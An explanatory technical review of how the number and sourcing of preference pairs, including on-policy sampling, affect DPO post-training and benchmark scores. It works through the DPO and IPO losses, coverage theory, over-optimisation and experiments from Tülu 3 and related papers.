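# Preference data scaling in language-model post-training: whether more pairs, and on-policy pairs, improve benchmark results

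## Preference pairs, DPO and the meanings of "more" and "on-policy"

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all the further training that turns the model into an assistant. Preference tuning is a stage of post-training that uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. It adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

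People used to label preference pairs, but language models can now both write the responses and pick the better one. Pairs have therefore become cheap, and open developers train on hundreds of thousands of them. It is not obvious whether the extra pairs raise benchmark scores, or whether the model in training should write the responses itself. Researchers use both "more data" and "on-policy" in several senses, and a result for one sense may not hold for another.

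### The order of the stages

Much of the evidence comes from two recipes by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, training data and code. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did the same for Ai2's own base models at 7 and 32 billion. Both recipes have the same order of stages.

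Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. The combined datasets and their proportions are called the SFT mixture. Preference tuning comes next, and both recipes use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for it. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer, a program checks whether it is correct, and the training algorithm makes correct answers more likely. The program might compare the final number with a known solution, or count the paragraphs if the prompt asked for exactly three. Tülu 3 gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

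Each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous one produced, so comparing scores between stages shows what each adds. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 60.6 on Ai2's twelve development benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. *Tülu 3* (2024), Ai2's announcement of the models, reports narrow gains from RLVR of up to 1.7 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 3.3 on GSM8K and 1.3 on IFEval. The whole preference stage added about four points to the average. Any effect of the number or source of pairs is a fraction of a gain of roughly that size, which is the scale for judging a half-point difference between two datasets.

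### How developers make a synthetic pair

Most of the open datasets descend from one pipeline, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and it included models of different sizes from the same family so that a family's writing style would not become a proxy for quality. GPT-4 then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses in one request, which kept its scoring consistent across them, and had to write a rationale for its scores.

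Lambert and colleagues kept this design, updated the pool with newer models and used GPT-4o as the judge. They drew some prompts from the SFT mixture and some from outside it. To form each pair, they averaged each response's ratings on the four aspects, took the response with the highest average as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

Suppose the four responses to a prompt have average scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2. The first becomes the chosen response, and the rejected one is equally likely to be any of the other three, so the quality gap between them may be 0.25, 1 or 2.5 marks. DPO uses only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so it treats a gap of 0.25 the same as a gap of 2.5.

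Preference pairs can be built without a judge. For one part of their dataset, close to 20,000 pairs, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt with one of its constraints relaxed. They used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response, because it no longer satisfies the original prompt. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.

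### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model on the preference pairs to give any response a numerical score, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that these two steps can be combined into one.

Call the language model in training the policy, and write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x, where θ stands for its weights. A frozen copy, normally the SFT checkpoint, serves as the reference model, π_ref. The older procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected reward r(x, y), minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. The solution to that problem has a known form:

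π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. It is hopeless to compute, because it runs over every possible response. But the formula also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The standard model of preference data, due to Bradley and Terry, says that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms are identical and cancel. What is left involves nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. For a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, define the two log-ratios

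Δ_c = log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) and Δ_r = log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

and the loss for that pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · (Δ_c − Δ_r) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity inside σ is called the margin, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset.

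This example calculates the DPO loss for one preference pair, with β set to 0.1. At the first step, the policy and the reference are the same network, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Later in training, the log-ratio of the chosen response has risen to +2, which makes the response about 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The log-ratio of the rejected response has fallen to −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.474.

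Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.38 in the example, so repeating a pair that the policy already ranks correctly has less and less effect, though the effect never reaches zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5, and the same loss, as +2 and −3, even though the −1 means that the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned to write the chosen kind of response.

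The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so a long response can build up a large log-ratio from tiny changes at each token. The length-normalised form of DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, written |y_c| and |y_r|:

L_norm = −log σ( β · Δ_c / |y_c| − β · Δ_r / |y_r| )

With the same log-ratios of +2 and −3, a β of 5, and lengths of 200 tokens for the chosen response and 100 for the rejected one, the chosen side contributes 5 × 2/200 = 0.05 and the rejected side 5 × 3/100 = 0.15. The margin is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.598. The two forms use different scales for β. A β of 5 in the length-normalised loss is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token response, and to a smaller β for a longer one.

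Lambert and colleagues used this version, with β = 5, for their final 8B and 70B models, partly to offset human and machine judges' preference for long answers. The version borrows from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which averaged log-probabilities over tokens and dropped the reference model.

### Four things that "more data" can mean

The plainest sense of "more" is more unique prompts. For example, a developer with 100,000 pairs, each on a different prompt, could find another 100,000 prompts and make one pair for each, so that the model trains on new subjects and kinds of request. Lambert and colleagues meant this when they reported that a larger preference set improved their scores.

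A dataset can also grow while its prompts stay the same. Four responses to one prompt form six possible pairs, so UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts can yield about 383,000 pairs. Lambert and colleagues built a set of that size to compare with the original. *OffSeeker* (2026), a recipe for training research agents, pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, making four pairs. Pairs made this way overlap heavily. When four responses form six pairs, each response appears three times, so the dataset has six times as many pairs as one with a single pair per prompt but only twice as many distinct responses.

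"More" can also mean more training, measured in steps, each of which is one update of the weights on a batch of pairs. The 8B Tülu 3 model went once through 271,409 pairs in batches of 128, which comes to about 2,120 steps. Three passes over a third of those pairs would have taken the same number. A researcher who doubles a dataset and trains for one pass doubles both the variety of the pairs and the number of updates, and a change in the score could come from either. Training too long on a preference signal can also lower true quality or benchmark scores, which is called over-optimisation. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues explicitly used dataset size to set the length of training. They trained for one pass and tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate, because they had found that stopping early was important.

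Finally, a developer can draw more candidate responses for each prompt but keep only one pair. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and kept the best and the worst. Going from five candidates to ten would widen the quality gap within each pair without adding pairs. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average gap between the best and the worst would be 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.3 for five, and 3.1 for ten. Each additional candidate widens the gap by less, and part of the apparent gap is error, because the top response out of many is often one that the scorer overrates. Extra candidates require more sampling and scoring, but they don't lengthen training.

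### Degrees of "on-policy"

The DPO loss can be computed on responses from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as one of the method's advantages because developers can train on other models' text. In Rafailov and colleagues' original procedure, however, the reference model generated both responses. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they advised first training the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the source model.

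The argument for on-policy data starts from that mismatch. If other models generated all the pairs, DPO adjusts the probabilities of text that the policy would seldom produce, and the policy's own frequent mistakes may never appear among the rejected responses. Studies differ widely in how much of the text the policy must generate for a pair to count as on-policy.

In the weakest common sense of "on-policy", the SFT model writes one of the two responses in a pair. Lambert and colleagues call a dataset strictly on-policy when this holds for every pair and a different model writes the other response. If the other models are mostly stronger, they will supply most of the chosen responses, and the policy will mainly learn what to avoid. One component of the final Tülu 3 mix, with 19,444 pairs, is labeled on-policy.

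In a stricter version, the SFT model writes both responses. Meng and colleagues did this in their experiments on models that were already instruction-tuned, and they describe the result as closer to an on-policy setting. That caution is fair, because they generated all the data before preference tuning began, and the policy starts to move away from the SFT model with the first update. By the end of the run, it is learning from the responses of a somewhat different model.

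Resampling deals with that drift, and it can happen in rounds or continuously. The on-policy experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) resample in rounds. The current policy generates two answers to each prompt, PairRM labels them, and each new round uses the policy's latest checkpoint as its reference model. Continuous resampling is online training in the full sense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy generates several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, the highest and lowest scoring form a pair, and the DPO loss updates the weights. The next step begins with new responses. This loop again requires a reward model, which DPO had made unnecessary.

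Some papers define "on-policy" differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) counts responses as on-policy if they come from the model in training or from a recent checkpoint. It also analyses a hybrid in which the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones are newly generated. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, whichever model wrote it. A sentence from GPT-4 therefore qualifies if the SFT model might plausibly have written it. The paper's reason is that when the reference probability of a chosen response approaches zero, its log-ratio grows without limit and the gradient vanishes. That describes a limiting case more than a typical training run. At the first step the log-ratio is zero for every response, however unlikely, so the pair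 has its full weight. The gradient fades only after the policy has made the response far more probable than the reference does.

Switching from other models' responses to the policy's own also changes the quality gap between the responses in a pair, because samples from one model tend to be more alike than samples from a pool that ranges from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. A comparison that doesn't control for this gap can't separate its effect from the effect of using on-policy responses.

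### What the benchmarks measure

Seven benchmarks recur in these studies. An LLM judge grades two of them, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In the set-up Meng and colleagues describe, the judge is GPT-4 Turbo.

| Benchmark | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 open-ended requests; the score is the rate of wins against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, usually with a correction for length | LLM judge |
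| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problem-solving requests; the score is the rate of wins against an older GPT-4 | LLM judge |
| IFEval | Instructions with checkable constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs | Program |
| GSM8K | Word problems in grade-school mathematics | Program, by matching the final number |
| MATH | Competition problems in algebra, calculus and other fields | Program, by matching the answer |
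| AIME | Problems from a hard American school competition, with whole-number answers | Program, by matching the answer |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles, where clues fix who has which attribute | Program, by checking the completed grid |

Studies often condense results like these into one average, so a reader may not see which benchmarks produced a gain. When the 8B Tülu 3 model went from SFT to DPO, its average over twelve benchmarks rose by four points. More than two fifths of that rise came from AlpacaEval 2, which is graded by a judge model and went from 12.4 to 33.5. MATH rose from 31.5 to 42.0 and IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1, while the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

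The evidence has to show whether adding prompts, pairs or candidate responses raises benchmark scores when the SFT checkpoint, loss and length of training are fixed. Under the same conditions, it has to show whether scores improve when the policy generates one or both responses in a pair, and whether the policy must keep generating new responses as it changes. Any gain also has to be compared with what the same effort would achieve if it went into the SFT mixture or the DPO settings.

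## Theory and simulated-reward experiments on data size and sampling

A fixed set of preference pairs gives the model information only about responses like the ones in it. In theoretical work, coverage means how well those responses represent what a policy would write. Most of the mathematical case for on-policy data depends on coverage, which also limits how much a larger dataset can help.

### What the pairs leave out

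Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and C 1%. If a developer samples 30 pairs from it, C more likely than not appears in none of them. Annotators prefer A to B in three quarters of the comparisons. With β set to 1, the DPO loss on this data is lowest when the policy's odds of A over B are three times the reference model's. Both policies below meet that condition, so they have the same loss.

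| | A | B | C | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Policy 1 | 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 96 |

The coverage coefficient in the last column is the largest ratio between the probability that a policy gives a response and the probability that the source of the data gave it:

C(π) = max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

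Here μ is the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset, in this case the reference model. Policy 1 generates no response more than 1.5 times as often as the reference model does, so the pairs contain a fair sample of its output. Policy 2 nearly always generates C, which appears in none of the pairs, so the quality of its usual answer is unknown.

The objective from which DPO is derived would distinguish between these policies, because it penalizes divergence from the reference, which is 0.13 for policy 1 and 4.26 for policy 2. The DPO loss, however, computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. It does not favour policy 2, and a network that starts at the reference and trains briefly will probably end up nearer to policy 1, but the loss does not rule out policy 2.

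Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, applied this kind of analysis from reinforcement-learning theory to preference tuning. Their counterexample has three possible responses, one of which the reference model never generates. They assume that DPO learns the rewards of the other two almost perfectly, and show that the resulting policy can still be arbitrarily bad. If β is 0.1 and the policy's implicit reward for each of those two responses is 0.01 too low, their probabilities add up to about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which is absent from the data, and this makes the policy's divergence from the reference model infinite.

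They also prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the data, and C_glo is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the network could represent. They prove a bound of the same form for online reinforcement learning, but its constant covers only policies within a limited divergence of the reference. The online method gets no new preference labels. It trains a reward model on the same fixed pairs and uses it to score responses sampled from the policy. Its advantage is that it measures the divergence on the policy's own samples, so it would penalise a policy that drifted towards C. The proof requires the reward model's scores to stay within fixed limits, which developers can enforce by clipping them.

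These constants are not useful for planning a dataset. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the worst-case coefficient for a language model is at least 10³⁰. DPO often works even though the bound, taken at face value, provides no useful guarantee for it on any realistic dataset.

DPO can raise the probability of a good response missing from its training data because a network doesn't learn about each response separately. Song and colleagues showed this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses and kept the best response out of the data. DPO still raised the probability of that best response, even while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. When they repeated the test with 500 responses that had no features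 in common and pairs that covered half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, whose rewards were random.

The pairs therefore have to cover the features that determine quality, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every response. This suggests that a larger dataset should help when the added pairs contain features that the existing pairs lack. Pairs on new subjects can add such features, while another thousand pairs on the same prompts from the same model may add very few.

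Song and colleagues tested a variant of DPO that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs but adds a divergence penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and the UltraFeedback pairs, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.4 to 30.7. GSM8K scores hardly changed, at 73.6 and 73.8, both below the 74.9 that the model scored before this training. So some of the benefit of on-policy sampling needs no new preference labels, at least on a benchmark graded by a judge model. The variant still trailed full online reinforcement learning on summarisation, and Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole difference.

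### The coverage improvement principle

Song and colleagues treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. Coverage changes during training if the policy generates each new batch of responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed this change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

The coverage coefficient compares the variety of features in two policies' responses. Suppose that answers to a mathematics prompt either show worked steps or don't. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, carries information about which kind is better. An SFT model that shows its steps 1% of the time produces a mixed pair in about 2% of draws, while a target policy that shows them half the time would produce one in 50% of draws. The coefficient is the ratio of these two rates, about 25. If one round of training raises the share of answers with steps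 from 1% to 10%, then 18% of the next batch are mixed pairs and the coefficient drops to 2.8, so the policy's data can become much more useful before the policy is good. At 30%, the coefficient is 1.2.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. The SFT model starts within some distance R of the target policy, where distance means the gap between their parameters. It generates n pairs, and an annotator labels them.
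2. DPO fits the policy to this batch. The squared distance that remains is at most a constant times C(R)/n, where C(R) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it.
3. If n is large enough, the new distance is a fixed fraction of the old one.
4. The policies in this smaller region cover the target at least as well as the worst policy in the larger region did, so the same number of new pairs now carries more information.
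5. Each further round shrinks the distance by the same factor, until the squared distance reaches a floor of about R²/n.

Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and its floor no longer depends on how well the SFT model covered the target.

They compare this with a lower bound for any learner, DPO or otherwise, that samples only from the SFT model. Its worst-case error is at least of order √(C(R)/n), so poor initial coverage inflates the error at every dataset size. To get within ε of the target, the offline learner needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs, while the on-policy learner needs the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε). With C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms, the offline learner needs about a million pairs and the on-policy learner about 39,000. Both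 need at least C(R) pairs before they learn anything useful, so on-policy sampling does not make up for starting with a model that almost never writes a good response.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the annotator reports them faithfully. The log-probability of a response under the policy must change linearly with the response's features, and some setting of the policy's parameters must match the target exactly. The target's own responses must vary in every feature, coverage must worsen in a regular way with distance, and DPO must find the exact minimum of its loss in each round. The batch size must also exceed a threshold that is proportional to C(R), with further factors for the number of features. Training a language model for one pass with a noisy LLM judge violates most of these conditions. The mechanism and the direction of the effect carry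 over, but the rates are a guide at most.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a slightly stronger assumption on coverage, the best schedule uses a large batch at the start, when coverage is poor, and another at the end, when the policy needs precision. The batches in between can be much smaller.

The lower bound applies only to pairs sampled from the SFT model. Kim and colleagues note that if other models wrote the responses, those models' coverage of the target replaces C(R), and it could be better or worse. A stronger model that regularly writes the kind of response the policy should learn might cover the target well from the start. The researchers also construct a fixed sampling distribution, computed before training, that removes the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, and two rounds are enough. The theory therefore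 shows that repeated sampling beats sampling once from a model that covers the target badly, but not that on-policy pairs are better than off-policy pairs in general.

One experiment tested the prediction on a summarisation task, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model as the annotator. The summaries kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO, whereas a model trained for five passes over the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. Both runs made the same number of passes over the same prompts, but the on-policy run had five times as many distinct pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of more pairs.

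### Why DPO over-optimises on a finite dataset

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues traced the decline over those five passes to the labels, an explanation that doesn't involve coverage.

Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The DPO margin that reproduces this preference is log 4, or about 1.39, which at β = 0.1 means a gap of 13.9 between the two log-ratios. But a typical dataset contains the pair once, with a single label. If that label favors A, then A wins 100% of the time in the data, and only an infinite margin matches that rate. Changing β does not help, because β only rescales the gap, and an infinite margin needs an infinite gap at any β. The constraint meant to keep the policy near the reference therefore stops working for pairs with the fewest labels. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026)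 state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the ideal margin is log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the probability that the first response wins. This margin goes to infinity as η approaches 1.

In practice the policy never reaches an infinite margin, because a pair has less effect on training as its margin grows. One pass over a large dataset leaves most margins small. Repeated passes over the same pairs increase the risk of overfitting, because they keep pushing the policy in directions supported by only a single label. New pairs reduce this risk. If they resemble the old ones but some of their labels disagree, no infinite margin can fit them all, so the best fit is a finite one.

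Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), that gives every pair a finite target. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes it, the loss is

L_IPO = ( β · Δ_c − β · Δ_r − 1/2 )²

The IPO loss is smallest when the margin is exactly one half, and it rises again if the margin grows further. According to the survey, DPO was prone to overfitting in a small synthetic experiment, and IPO could avoid it.

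Some of the error remains however large the dataset is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Real annotators may prefer A to C only 73% of the time, because they judge different pairs on different grounds. No set of scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three figures. Wills and colleagues prove that this mismatch sets a lower bound on DPO's loss, which a larger network can't reduce. More pairs can't reduce it either, because they reduce only the error from estimating preferences on a finite sample.

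Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, link over-optimisation to coverage. They blame over-optimisation on DPO's lack of pessimism. In their example, the first of two responses has a slightly higher learned reward than the second, but that reward is based on far less evidence. DPO favours the first response, although the second is the sensible choice.

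Their remedy, PEPO, splits the dataset into several equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style model on each. The probability of a response in the final policy is proportional to the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, after an adjustment for scale. A response that only one of them likes therefore loses out. They prove that the shortfall of this policy, against any comparison policy π*, shrinks with the number of pairs N at a rate of √(C*/N), where

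C* = the average over prompts of Σ_y π*(y|x)² / μ(y|x)

This coefficient depends on how well the data covers one good policy. The corresponding guarantee for plain DPO uses the worst coefficient over all policies. In the example with A, B and C, the coefficient is about 1.25 for policy 1 and 100 for the worst case, a policy that always writes C. PEPO achieves its single-policy guarantee without access to μ. This matters for datasets like UltraFeedback, where some responses came from GPT-4 and nobody outside OpenAI can compute their probabilities.

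The theorem holds in the tabular setting, where each prompt-response pair has its own parameter and nothing learned about one pair carries over to another. Its bound includes the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, which for a language model makes the bound far too large to be informative about a real dataset. The theorem also does not prove that DPO must over-optimise on a given dataset.

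Barla and colleagues trained several models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tracked their AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting models. With DPO, the win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply for every starting model. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss didn't select the best checkpoint, so developers have to track benchmark results directly. With PEPO, which splits the data among the members of an ensemble, the win rate rose and then held steady when there were enough members. However, two of the models got worse with more than two members, because each member had too few pairs to learn from.

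### Gold reward models and 300,000 comparisons

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true quality score for every response, which human annotators can't provide in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose outputs they defined as the true quality scores. They used the gold model to label preference pairs and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then selected responses that the proxy scored highly and scored them with the gold model.

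Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose with the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, then peaked and fell. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later reported the same rise and fall in gold reward for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for that formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model from Nvidia, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 user prompts from the chatbot-comparison site Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the responses without reusing any, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons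 on two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 on all 1,000.

To test each proxy, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses each. They let the proxy pick the best of N responses, tried many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward that it reached. This is the reward at the ideal stopping point, before over-optimisation sets in. Across ten datasets, the peak closely followed

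peak gain = a + b · √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between the ten results, against 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and with that proxy the data can't tell the two apart. With the larger proxies, the square-root form had a small but statistically significant advantage.

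Either way, returns diminish quickly. According to the formula, the last doubling, from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000, accounts for a little under a tenth of the gain between 600 and 300,000. Repeating that whole gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But on this curve, more data of the same quality always raises the best reachable reward, if only slightly, provided that the developer stops at the right point.

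Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the gold rewards of responses follow a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contains no information about any others. The best a policy can do is to pick the highest-scoring response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve grows only with √(2 log m). They prove that the gain satisfies

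gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the limit on the policy's divergence from its starting point, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With too little divergence, the policy does not use all the information in the data, and with too much it starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Doubling the data adds only 0.69 to log M, so it justifies only slightly more divergence from the reference. The formula still held even though the real gold scores were visibly skewed rather than normally distributed.

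To test label noise, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. This result is reassuring for anyone who uses an LLM judge, but random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones because they cancel out as the dataset grows. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, adding more of its labels reinforces that preference.

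Every prompt contributes exactly 300 pairs, so the number of prompts and the number of pairs rise together, and the curve can't separate their effects. A developer who has 1,000 pairs on 1,000 prompts can't infer from it what another 1,000 prompts would add, or whether a second pair per prompt would do as well. Larger datasets also led to more weight updates, because each proxy made one pass in batches of 600. The smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500, so some of the improvement at the low end may come from the extra updates.

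Aouad and colleagues also never trained a policy. They reranked responses from a fixed model, or reweighted them as an idealised form of reinforcement learning would. DPO changes a network's weights, and its results also depend on the learning rate, on β and on what else the network forgets. All the responses in the training pairs came from the same model that produced the test responses, so coverage was about as good as it can be. The experiment did not test pairs from other sources.

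The largest gap is between the gold score and benchmark results. A gold reward model rates each response with a single number, which can rise because answers become clearer or more polite. Program-graded benchmarks such as GSM8K and IFEval don't measure those qualities. Simulated preferences can show how well a proxy reproduces the preferences of the gold model that labelled its data, but not whether those preferences track the skills that benchmarks measure.

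### From a better reward model to benchmark scores

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how a better reward model affects benchmark results. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a predecessor of the Tülu 3 models, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy writes responses and a reward model scores them.

They improved the reward model in two ways, by increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters and by adding five other preference datasets to the UltraFeedback training data. They then tested each reward model directly, on RewardBench and by having it choose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. Finally, they trained a policy with each reward model, using the same UltraFeedback prompts.

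| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, six datasets | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, six datasets | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The SFT model had scored 46.0 on GSM8K and 56.8 on average. The larger reward model added another five points on GSM8K but little elsewhere, so the average rose by only 0.6. Training the reward model on extra data helped less. The extra data improved the 13B reward model by almost 19 points on RewardBench, but the resulting policy did slightly worse on GSM8K and on average than the one whose reward model used UltraFeedback alone. With the 70B reward model, the extra data raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by about five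 points and lowered its GSM8K score by more than six.

The five added datasets differ from UltraFeedback in source and quality as well as size, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange especially hurt the 70B model. Still, the result contradicts the simplest reading of the gold-reward curves, that more comparisons make a better reward model, which in turn makes a better policy. More comparisons did improve the reward model in most of the direct tests, but better reward models mostly did not improve the policy.

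The choice of prompts mattered more for mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues trained the policy on GSM8K's training questions, using a 70B reward model to score its answers, their best model reached 62%. Those questions had no preference labels. The gain did not carry over to a general mix of prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback while keeping the total at about 61,000 slightly lowered the average score for all four reward models.

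With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell. A gold-reward curve has one peak, where a developer can stop training. Scores on different benchmarks peak at different times, so the best length of training, and therefore the best number of pairs for a single pass, depends on which scores the developer wants to raise.

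## Experiments that vary the size of the preference dataset

According to the simulated-reward curves, each doubling of the data should bring a slightly smaller gain than the last, as long as training stops at the right point. Results from real models are less regular. In Tülu 3, adding pairs raised scores when the pairs had new prompts but not when they reused old ones. In Olmo 3, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

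### New and repeated prompts in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues ran most of their tests of preference data on the 8B model. To test the effect of dataset size, they built datasets with increasing numbers of pairs, each pair with its own prompt, then trained a model with DPO on each dataset and compared the benchmark scores. Models trained on the larger datasets scored noticeably higher on several benchmarks. This is the main evidence from an open recipe that more preference data helps, and they cite it as their reason for making their final datasets much bigger than most public ones.

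Lambert and colleagues then enlarged UltraFeedback without adding prompts, pairing its responses in more ways to make versions with 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The average score with 383,000 pairs was about the same as with 64,000, though scores fell slightly on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They concluded that developers should focus on collecting unique prompts and mixing them well.

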